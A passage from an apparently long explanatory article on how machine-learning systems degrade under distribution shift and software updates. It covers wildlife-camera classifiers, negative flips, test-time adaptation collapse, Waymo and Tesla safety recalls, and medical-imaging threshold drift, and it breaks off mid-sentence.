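Updating every month isn't clearly right either. For another test, the researchers collected update decisions from 80 cameras. In half of these decisions, updating improved accuracy in the next period, and skipping the update would have left accuracy at 64.6% instead of 89.6%. In the other half, updating reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 65.3%.

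Simple rules could not tell these cases apart. One rule was to update when the model's confidence on the new images was low, and another was to update when their features lay far from those of earlier labelled images. Both were right 47–48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Following them gave average accuracies of 75.9% and 76.4%, compared with 77.4% for random choices and 87.8% for perfect ones.

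The even split was deliberate, so the test doesn't show how often updates do harm in practice. The rules may have failed because they check for signs of change in images already collected, but an update's value also depends on which animals appear the next month and how well the model learns from the new labels.

### Forgetting what the model already knew

A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different classes. Training that reduces errors on deer may therefore also change how the model responds to badgers, and the loss won't measure the damage if the training set has no badgers. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

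Developers can protect old classes by keeping their images in the training set, as StreamTrap does. But a camera's archive can't protect a species that the camera has hardly ever photographed, even if BioCLIP 2 learned to recognise it from other sources. At ten cameras, the researchers added such species to the test. They also tried removing the local species list, so that the model had to choose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark:

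| Model | Usual test | Rare species added | No local list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 82.5% | 73.1% | 37.8% |
| Recipe, past images | 83.7% | 73.4% | 76.7% |
| Recipe, images from every period | 88.3% | 66.8% | 86.1% |

The model trained on the most local data performed best on the usual species but worst once the test included rare ones. The researchers suspect that it adapted too closely to the common animals. This is a serious drawback for conservation work, where the rare species may be the reason for installing the camera. Without a list of local species, however, training on data from the site roughly doubled accuracy, probably because it taught the model which species live there.

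One partial remedy is weight interpolation, which averages the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models:

θ(α) = α·θ_original + (1 − α)·θ_fine-tuned

If fine-tuning moved a parameter from 1.0 to 2.0 and α is 0.3, the combined model uses 1.7. This single model takes no more compute to run than either original. At 50 cameras, interpolation raised the recipe's accuracy from 79.8% to 83.2%, closing about half the gap to the 87.0% reached by training on every period.

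Two other corrections helped. Fine-tuning tends to suppress the scores of species missing from the training images, and adding a constant to those scores raised accuracy to 83.7%. Choosing the best of the current and earlier model versions for each new period raised it to 86.1%. It makes sense to keep old versions because last winter's model may suit this winter better than autumn's does.

These gains are upper limits because the researchers chose the constant, the model version and α by looking at the test results, which an ecologist can't do in advance.

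### New errors behind a better average

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 92%. It could do this by fixing 5% of cases and breaking another 3%:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 87% | 3% | 90% |
| Old model wrong | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Total | 92% | 8% | 100% |

On 10,000 images, the update fixes 500 errors and introduces 300, which raises accuracy by two percentage points. More than a third of the new model's errors are on images that the old one classified correctly. The same improvement could come from fixing errors on 2% of images and introducing none, or from fixing 10% and introducing errors on another 8%, so average accuracy alone doesn't show how many new errors an update introduces.

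Errors introduced by an update can be more disruptive than existing ones, because users and other software have come to rely on cases the old version handled correctly. Driving software can also regress, as Waymo's did around school buses in 2025.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call the broken cases negative flips. They measured them on ImageNet after several kinds of update:

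| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Larger network | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% |
| Twice as many training images | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% |
| 500 classes added to the original 500 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 8.1% |

The first row shows how much changes by chance when a developer trains the same network again. The third row is closest to an ordinary retraining cycle. Doubling the training images corrected about 8.9% of cases and introduced errors in 4.0%, so about three in ten of the images whose result changed went from right to wrong. Fine-tuning the old model instead of starting from scratch did not eliminate these new errors.

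Yan and colleagues reduced it with focal distillation, which penalises a new model for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right:

extra loss = Σ_i [α + β·c_i] · D_i

D_i is the distance between the two models' outputs on training image i, and c_i is 1 if the old model classified that image correctly and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, the method cut negative flips from 6.4% to about 2.4% when the update retrained the same network design. When the update switched to a larger network, the method cut them from 4.9% to 2.9% but raised the new model's error rate from 25.9% to 26.3%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks for each version cut negative flips further, to 1.7% for the same network design, but running 16 networks takes too much compute for most products.

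Adding classes to a model still causes errors on the old ones. In tests reported in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), 9.2% of the old classes' images in ImageNet went from correctly to incorrectly classified, as did 14.0% in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The paper's method gives new classes a head start during training, so the model must learn to recognise the old classes by a wider margin. It also uses distillation from the old model and from an independently trained new one. Together, these techniques cut the error rates to about 6% on ImageNet and 9.3% on CIFAR-100.

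If developers could predict which cases an update would break, they could send those cases to the old model or to a person. Yan and colleagues found that images the update broke tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many images it did not break. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal predicts these failures in every setting.

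Without such a signal, developers have to check which test cases newly fail, as well as the totals. In the earlier test with 100 partly hidden pedestrians, misses fell from 10 to 2. The update might have fixed eight misses and caused no new ones, or fixed all ten and caused two new ones. Two new misses would call for a closer look before release.

### Models that adjust themselves during use

Test-time adaptation avoids the wait for labels and a new release. The model adjusts its own parameters on the unlabelled images it receives in use. An influential method is Tent, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, which tries to make the model's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

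H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, a prediction of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. For each batch of images, Tent does the following:

1. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each internal feature channel from the new images, replacing the values from training.
2. It rescales each feature value z to γ(z − μ)/σ + β and makes its predictions.
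3. It changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy, for example γ ← γ − η·∂H/∂γ, where η sets the step size.
4. It uses the new γ and β for the next batch.

These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. On CIFAR-10 images with severe artificial corruption, Tent reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. The first step alone, updating the means and standard deviations, reduced it to 17.3%, so it accounted for most of the gain. On ImageNet-C, the error rate was 49.9% with the first step alone and 44.0% with Tent.

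Lowering entropy makes the model more certain of its leading answer, whether or not that answer is right. This can help if most of the answers are right to begin with. When Wang and colleagues applied a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its initial error rate was 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%.

### Collapse over long streams

Mistakes can also compound. If Tent makes a model more confident that some foxes are dogs, the model becomes more likely to label images in the next batch as dogs. Over a long stream, it may end up assigning nearly every image to a few classes, which researchers call collapse.

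Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RDumb* on streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gave way to another. On the easiest streams, the unadapted model averaged 34.1% accuracy and Tent averaged 3.9%. They report that all but one of the leading methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than no adaptation. Recalculating the means and standard deviations without any learning was safe and reached 42.6%. The paper's own remedy, restoring the original parameters every 1,000 batches, reached 49.3%.

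Resetting an adapted model on a fixed schedule can discard useful adjustments or come too late. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposes resetting the model only when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their recent average. The reset starts with the layers nearest the output and extends further back if the concentration is severe. On the hardest streams, this method still misclassified almost four images in five, although its 22.2% accuracy was well above the 15.4% of the next best method and the 1.3% of the unadapted model.

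Other methods use two copies of the model. A student learns from a teacher's predictions on altered versions of each image, and the teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's:

θ_teacher ← β·θ_teacher + (1 − β)·θ_student

Here β is a number just below 1 that sets how slowly the teacher changes. With the usual value of 0.999, the original parameters make up only 0.7% of the teacher after 5,000 updates, so the teacher eventually absorbs the student's mistakes. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods on five long streams with two batch sizes. In 21 of the 40 combinations, accuracy ended at least one point below that of the unadapted model. Freezing the teacher reduced that number to three.

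The frozen teacher also kept the rate of negative flips steady, while that rate rose over the stream in most of the original methods. But the frozen teacher can limit useful learning. On a long stream of corrupted ImageNet pictures, the CoTTA method scored 52.8% with the moving teacher and 35.4% with the frozen one.

Short tests can miss these failures. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in Tent or two other methods over 256 batches. When a corruption returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy rose slightly, from 74.4% to 76.4% in one case. Press and colleagues used streams more than 400 times as long. In another experiment by Sójka and colleagues, a very slowly changing teacher beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions of a test sequence but fell well below it by the hundredth repetition.

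Most of this evidence comes from artificially altered pictures, so it is uncertain how soon a model would collapse on images from a real camera. A developer that uses such a method still needs a way to detect collapse and restore the original parameters, because tests before release cover only those parameters.

### Retraining against a frozen model on street video

A developer could also start with a stronger model and leave it unchanged. *DIALER* (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared this approach with four systems that retrain continually on video from street and vehicle cameras. Ekya retrains at fixed intervals, and AdaInf retrains when accuracy drops. RECL and MOCHA save computing by reusing earlier models that suit the current conditions. In all four, a larger network labels some of the new images.

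The frozen model, DINOv3-S, has 21 million parameters and was trained partly to imitate a model with 7 billion. Ryu and colleagues cropped road users and vehicles from four driving datasets and sorted them into six classes. They used the first half of each dataset to prepare the models and replayed the second half as a live stream. Each system used the same graphics processor for classification and retraining.

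The frozen model averaged 88.8% accuracy whether it handled one stream or eight. The retraining systems became less accurate as more streams left less computing power for retraining, and the frozen model outperformed them by up to 16%. The frozen model used 6% to 47% of the processor's time, while the retraining systems used nearly all of it.

The retraining systems used ResNet-18, an older and weaker network than DINOv3-S, so this result doesn't show that retraining itself is harmful. Much of the difference may come from the 1.7 billion images used to pretrain DINOv3-S, and retraining that model might have improved it further. The result still suggests that a developer with limited computing power should try a better pretrained model before building a system for constant retraining.

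The 88.8% average also concealed large differences between classes. Cars and people were common in every stream, while each of the other four classes made up less than 10% of the objects:

| Class | Accuracy of the frozen model |
|---|---|
| Car | 98.4% |
| Person | 95.5% |
| Bus | 73.1% |
| Motorcycle | 67.2% |
| Bicycle | 66.8% |
| Truck | 53.8% |

The frozen model classified 41% of trucks as cars, but only 0.5% of cars as trucks. Its accuracy on the four rare classes together was 61.0%. Ryu and colleagues report these results by class only for the frozen model, so their comparison doesn't show whether the retraining systems classified trucks more accurately.

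The correction system, DIALER, uses the computing power that the frozen model leaves free. Before deployment, it finds common confusions in labelled data, such as trucks classified as cars, and trains a small correction model for each. After deployment, it checks only low-confidence predictions of common classes. The first check reuses features that the frozen model has already computed, and slower checks process the image again if there is time.

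The correction raised rare-class accuracy by 14.0 points, to about 75%. The first check alone raised accuracy on trucks from 53.8% to 71.5%, and the slower checks added only one more point. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points for cars and 0.4 for people. In a stream with 6,500 cars and 400 trucks, the system would classify about 75 more trucks correctly but misclassify about 50 more cars. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the software uses the labels.

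A correction prepared in advance can't help with a class nobody anticipated, and it may stop working if conditions change too much. Ryu and colleagues suggest combining it with periodic retraining for those cases.

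## Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026: failures, fixes and recurrences

In the United States, a manufacturer that fixes a safety defect must file a public recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describing the defect, the events that led to the recall and the planned remedy. This applies even when the product is software and the remedy is an over-the-air update. A company with cars on public roads can't rerun a month of traffic with and without the update, the way researchers can replay a month of camera images.

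Waymo filed six such reports between May 2025 and November 2026. Each identifies a fault and most give a date for the fix, so later events of the same kind are evidence about how well the fix worked. Not all the faults were in perception. A car can fail to recognise a scene, mispredict what other road users will do, or choose a bad response to a scene that it has recognised correctly. The five most recent recalls include examples of each:

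| Scene | Recall | Vehicles | Main fault, by Waymo's account | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 25E084 | 3,067 | Prediction | Software update, November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 26E026 | 3,791 | Response | Limits on where and when cars drive, April 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | 26E035 | 3,871 | Recognition, response or both | Software update, June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 26E086 | 4,488 | Recognition, at least in part | No driverless freeway driving; no final remedy by 30 November 2026 |
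| Officers directing traffic | 26E087 | 4,488 | Response, after losing sight of the officer | Software updates, September to November 2026 |

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo told NHTSA that its software also had features to keep its cars from blocking school buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After this change, the features could make a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on while the stop arm was still out, because the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus.

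The cars had detected the buses, so more labelled pictures of school buses would not have fixed the problem. The features for keeping out of the way were older than the August release, and only the predictions they relied on had changed. In effect, Waymo had created a distribution shift inside its own software, because those features began to receive different inputs although the streets were the same.

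Waymo's monitoring found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in illegal passes. On 30 October the company decided on a hotfix, an update outside its normal release schedule, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last from 14 November, but no collisions.

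The cause that Waymo filed can't explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents in Atlanta beginning in May 2025, three months before the August release. Better predictions would not have made the flashing lights and stop sign visible in the case that prompted NHTSA's first investigation. Waymo said that the car had approached from an angle at which they were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

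Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the hotfix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. These are weak evidence that the hotfix failed, because some of the cars may not have had it yet. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta nine by late January 2026. The Austin district said that violations had continued after the December recall, and these later incidents are stronger evidence.

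*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on one of these incidents. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

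The assistant's mistake was the immediate cause, and Koopman lists such mistakes among the weaknesses of remote assistance. But the car presumably sent the question because its software had not resolved it. Illegal passing thus had at least three causes: changed predictions, signals hidden from the sensors and a wrong answer from a person. The hotfix mainly addressed the changed predictions, although Waymo says the release contained other improvements around school buses.

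On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to investigate whether a remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the update. The update therefore did not end the behaviour, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the hotfix was complete, and almost a year has passed since, so most incidents could fall in the longer period even at a much lower rate.

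Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. In January it had said that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. If they met 3,000 a week, 20 school weeks without a citation would cover 60,000 encounters, and the rule of three would put the citation rate below about one in 20,000. The rate of illegal passes could be higher, because cameras and police officers don't record every pass.

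### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, during extreme weather. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and continued.

Here too, the perception system at least reported a possible hazard, but the software treated "possibly impassable" as a reason to slow down rather than stop. Stopping for every sheet of water would also be a mistake, since most wet roads are passable. Deciding when to stop is like setting a detection threshold. If driving into deep water is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 0.5%. Better depth estimates would help, and so would responding more cautiously to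 the same estimates.

In April 2026, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, targeting faster roads. It still owed regulators a final remedy on 11 May, according to NHTSA's letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). That month Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The later floods may have been on slower streets that the April limits did not cover, or in places where forecasts and maps gave no warning.

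### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo began using freeways for its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Over the following year, its recall filings described 24 events in which cars entered construction zones or closed lanes. Waymo responded to each group of events with a new restriction or fix:

| Dates in 2026 | Events | Waymo's response |
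|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix, past ramp-closure signs | Freeway limits until it had improved how cars handle closures |
| 18 May | Seven in the Bay Area, between cones | Freeway pause, then a software update from 16 to 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight in closed lanes | New operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three in a closed section of US 101 | Further limits, then a nationwide freeway pause |

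The spring events had more than one cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. These construction zones were planned in advance, so better information about closures could keep cars away even if they missed the signs. For the Bay Area events, Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car with the second fault could have detected the cones and still driven between them.

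A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that during a ride through a construction zone that May, there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up.

The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones and give them more weight against other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which can reduce harm even if recognition is uncertain. Outside the driving software, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and enabled remote assistants to help more. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. Public rides began returning on 30 July, starting in Phoenix, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

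Waymo's cars then began entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In the first eight, the cars failed to identify lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo narrowed its operating domain on 6 November to keep cars away from such lanes, but the three cars on 9 November still entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 events.

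California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the latest events had followed both the corrective actions taken after May and a more recent restriction. It will lift the ban only after Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. By 17 November Waymo had also paused driverless freeway service in the rest of the country. Until then it had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City service continued, with over half a million trips a week.

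The department also cited an event on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where highway patrol cars were creating a traffic break by driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past them and, according to Rivers, briefly used the shoulder. Patrol cars, lanes and slow traffic are all familiar, but the police cars' movement was an instruction to stay back. This closely resembles Koopman's example of a worker holding a stop sign.

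#### Whether the June update helped

The number of events changed little. There were 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If Waymo's cars drove the same number of freeway miles in both periods, the rate per mile fell by only about a fifth, which could easily be chance. If they drove three times as many in the autumn, it fell by about 73%. Restrictions interrupted driving in the spring, and Waymo extended freeway service to Austin in September, so freeway mileage may well have risen, but the recall filings don't show by how much.

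The counts also overstate the number of independent events. The three cars on 9 November entered the same closure, and the groups of five and seven in the spring may each have entered a single closure too. Because all the cars run the same software, an arrangement of cones that confuses one car can confuse every car that reaches it. With so few separate closures, the effect of the update would be uncertain even if the exact mileage were known.

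TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* objects to treating construction zones as edge cases, because they are a daily feature of American freeways. Construction zones are common as a category, but crews close lanes with different combinations of signs, cones, trucks and patrol cars, and a system may handle some combinations and fail on others. The recurrence is equally consistent with a long tail of layouts and with a general weakness that the update never fixed. Waymo would have to publish results by type of closure to show which explanation is right.

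### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed recall 26E087 on the same day as the closed-lane recall. At an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, a car had recognised an officer's signal to stop and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the intersection ahead cleared, and the car moved forward without permission. It collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found no other collision linked to this fault.

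The software interpreted the officer's signal correctly while the officer was visible, but stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of sight. A test on single images could have missed this failure. Fixing it may require better memory or a different rule for when an instruction expires, and training on more pictures of police officers would not necessarily provide either.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May 2026 and the first updates to mid-September. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the updates on 6 November, six months after the crash. By the end of November, the completed fix had been in place for less than a month, too short a time to judge whether it will last.

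Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled the software in 105 vehicles (recall 26E044), as Campbell (2026) reported on 17 July in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*. Smoke can hide a real obstacle, and it can also reflect enough lidar light to look like one.

### What recall filings leave out

A recall filing counts events but rarely opportunities for them. To measure how well a fix worked, an engineer would compare

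failure rate = failures / encounters with that kind of scene

before and after the update. Waymo's filings don't give the number of closed lanes that its cars passed correctly, or the number of flooded roads at which they stopped. They do put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100%, but that means only that every car in the recall had the affected software or operating limits. It doesn't mean that every car would fail.

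The number of known failures also depends on who is looking for them. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing them illegally, so the school district could find cases by itself. Few closed freeway lanes have anything similar. A company's own monitoring catches some of the failures that outsiders don't record, but it can miss the same things the car misses.

Filing dates can also mislead, because a recall may be filed months after the fix. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers (NHTSA, 2025). It had already installed the remedy between 7 November and 26 December 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). During discussions with the agency, Waymo reported nine additional collisions, the last on 11 December, while the update was still reaching the fleet. Waymo says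 the new version significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. The later recalls concern other scenes, which is mildly encouraging, but the absence of another recall for barrier collisions doesn't establish their rate either.

The filings also do not show which part of the retraining cycle produced an improvement. When Waymo says an update improved recognition of construction zones, engineers may have retrained a model on new examples, lowered a threshold, added a hand-written rule about cones or combined several of these. The school-bus fix stopped cars from giving priority to getting out of the way. That sounds like a rule change, but retraining a model that chooses the car's path could have the same effect. The recalls are therefore evidence about updating as a whole, and only indirect evidence about learning from more data.

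### Braking with nothing ahead

Most of Waymo's recalls concern cars that kept going when they should have stopped. Drivers call the opposite error phantom braking, and it has a longer public record in driver-assistance systems, which leave a person in charge of the car.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla in February 2022, after complaints that cars slowed suddenly with adaptive cruise control engaged and nothing ahead in their lane. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). NHTSA had received 1,182 reports and Tesla 25,731, for a combined total of about 25,900 after removing duplicates. A typical report described a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the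 accelerator, and investigators identified no collisions.

Distribution shift is a plausible explanation for part of this. Many complaints mentioned sunny roads with shadows, and some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A shadow can resemble an obstacle in an image, and the newer cars had no radar to check the image against. But the timing alone does not prove that the sensor change caused the braking, and news coverage also affected how many people complained.

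Tesla released updates to reduce unexpected braking in February and March 2022. Reports of the problem later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The drop suggests that the updates worked, although some owners may have stopped reporting. NHTSA's summary has no figures on missed hazards, so it is unclear whether Tesla accepted more of them in exchange for fewer false alarms. The agency closed the case because it saw little hazard to drivers, but stated that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

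False alarms have done more harm in a Honda case. NHTSA was investigating automatic emergency braking in 2019–2022 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles. Its record listed 475 reports of vehicles braking with no apparent obstacle, with three crashes and eight injuries. The investigation covered 295,125 vehicles as of January 2025, according to FOX 5 DC's *US probing 295K Honda vehicles over inadvertent automatic emergency braking* (2025).

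That is about one report for every 620 Hondas, compared with one for every 27 Teslas, yet only the Honda reports included crashes. Publicity may explain some of the difference in reporting, so these ratios can't be used to compare false-alarm rates. A count of false alarms is also a poor measure of harm, because a brief loss of speed that the driver can override is less dangerous than hard emergency braking in front of another car.

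### Fewer injury crashes on average

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than its list of recalls might suggest. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In terms of crash rates:

1 − (Waymo's injury crashes per mile / human injury crashes per mile) = 0.82

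The human and driverless crash rates have to come from comparable driving because crash rates vary between cities and types of road. If Waymo drove mostly in dense city traffic and the human figure came from all American roads, the difference between the rates would reflect both the driver and the place. Crash definitions also have to match. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so an uncorrected human rate is too low and makes driverless cars look worse by comparison. Correcting it requires an estimate of how many crashes went unreported.

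Waymo made the comparison itself and has an interest in the result. But it must report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check its crash figures more easily than the human estimate. An earlier version of the comparison, which Waymo was citing in December 2025, showed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) noted that Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI had independently supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

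A low average can coexist with repeated failures because it weights each kind of scene by how often cars meet it:

average crash rate = Σ_s w_s · r_s

where w_s is the share of miles driven in scene s and r_s is the crash rate there. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles in every kind of scene. A driverless fleet has 0.17 per million in ordinary scenes but 10 per million in one difficult scene that makes up 0.1% of its miles. Its average is 0.999 × 0.17 + 0.001 × 10, or about 0.18. The fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes overall, even though it is ten times as dangerous as a human driver in that one scene.

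The actual recall events had even less effect on the average, because most of them involved no crash. At the same invented human rate, human drivers would have about 270 injury crashes over 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about 49. If all 13 construction-zone events in the spring had ended in injury crashes, Waymo's total would have been 62, and its advantage would have fallen only from 82% to 77%. Thirteen such crashes would still have been a serious failure, especially for construction workers, who spend far more time beside closed lanes than other people.

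On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using a model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Even if the car braked faster than a person would have, it may have been going too fast for a street full of children. Blad reports that NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

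The average is also very uncertain for the rarest outcomes. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. Most of Waymo's miles were probably on city streets. Its cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, four months before it opened freeways to riders, and construction problems interrupted freeway service the following spring. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence about the city service that Waymo still runs than about the freeway driving that California stopped.

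## Medical imaging: changing scanners, patients and rules for updates

A company that sells software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) usually controls neither the scanners nor the programs that process their images, whereas Waymo chooses the cameras on its cars and knows when it replaces them. Changes in the images can be hard to see because each mammogram shows the same body part in much the same position, and a missed cancer may take years to be discovered.

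### What changes after installation

Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography systems in the United Kingdom for *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026). They found seven models of machine, and each model was in use with two to seven versions of its workstation software and three to ten versions or settings of image processing. In an earlier study they cite, an image-processing upgrade whose effect people could hardly see made an AI system recall about four times as many cases for further tests. Resetting the threshold brought the recall rate back to normal.

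| Change | Example | Usual kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner or image processing | An upgrade sharpens the images | Covariate shift |
| Patients | A clinic starts to see younger children | Covariate shift, often with label shift |
| Prevalence | More of the women screened have cancer | Label shift |
| Clinical practice | Doctors adopt a new definition of a disease | Concept shift |
| New disease | COVID-19 reaches a hospital | A class absent from training |

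Several of these changes often happen together. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a kidney-imaging model that did much worse in a test on current patients than it had in development. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and more of them had a blocked right kidney. Their images also looked different after the same preprocessing. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney improved its AUC only slightly.

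Whether a change in practice is concept shift depends on the label. If radiologists become stricter about whom they recall, a label for whether a radiologist would recall the woman can change for the same image, while a label for whether she has cancer stays the same.

Some changes stop a model from working at all. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms. One of them outlines arteries in the head and neck on CT scans, and it often crashed on the large images and thin slices from new photon-counting scanners. Specialists then had to outline the arteries by hand, which raised the median time from 19 minutes to 44. The clinic stopped sending the algorithm such images and developed a new model for them. Another algorithm stopped receiving images after a change to the series description that the routing software looked for.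 Staff noticed because its weekly run count fell to zero.

### A good AUC with the wrong threshold

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a network on 12,285 breast-screening cases. They set its threshold on images from one make of scanner so that sensitivity equalled specificity, the share of healthy cases that the model leaves unflagged. On three other makes, the AUC remained similar, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer equal at that threshold. The AUC did not reflect this change because it depends only on the order of the scores.

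On the worst of the three scanners, sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.30, where guessing gives 1 and a perfect model gives 2. The researchers then corrected the scores without using any labels:

new score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

F_new(s) is the share of scores from the new scanner that lie at or below s, and F_old⁻¹ gives the old scanner's score with that same share at or below it. For example, if 94% of scores are at or below 0.70 on the new scanner and 94% were at or below 0.55 on the old one, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.55. The correction raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity to 1.65, or about 83% each if the two were equal. The sum hardly changed on the other two scanners, where the old threshold had produced more of one kind of error and less of the other, and the correction reversed that shift.

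### Mammography software at 12 London sites

A more recent study observed the same problem in live use. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24. It read the mammograms of 9,266 women, but its results did not affect their care. The team had set the thresholds on images from around 2016. After about two weeks, they found that the software would have recalled far more women than the first human reader did, and they raised the thresholds:

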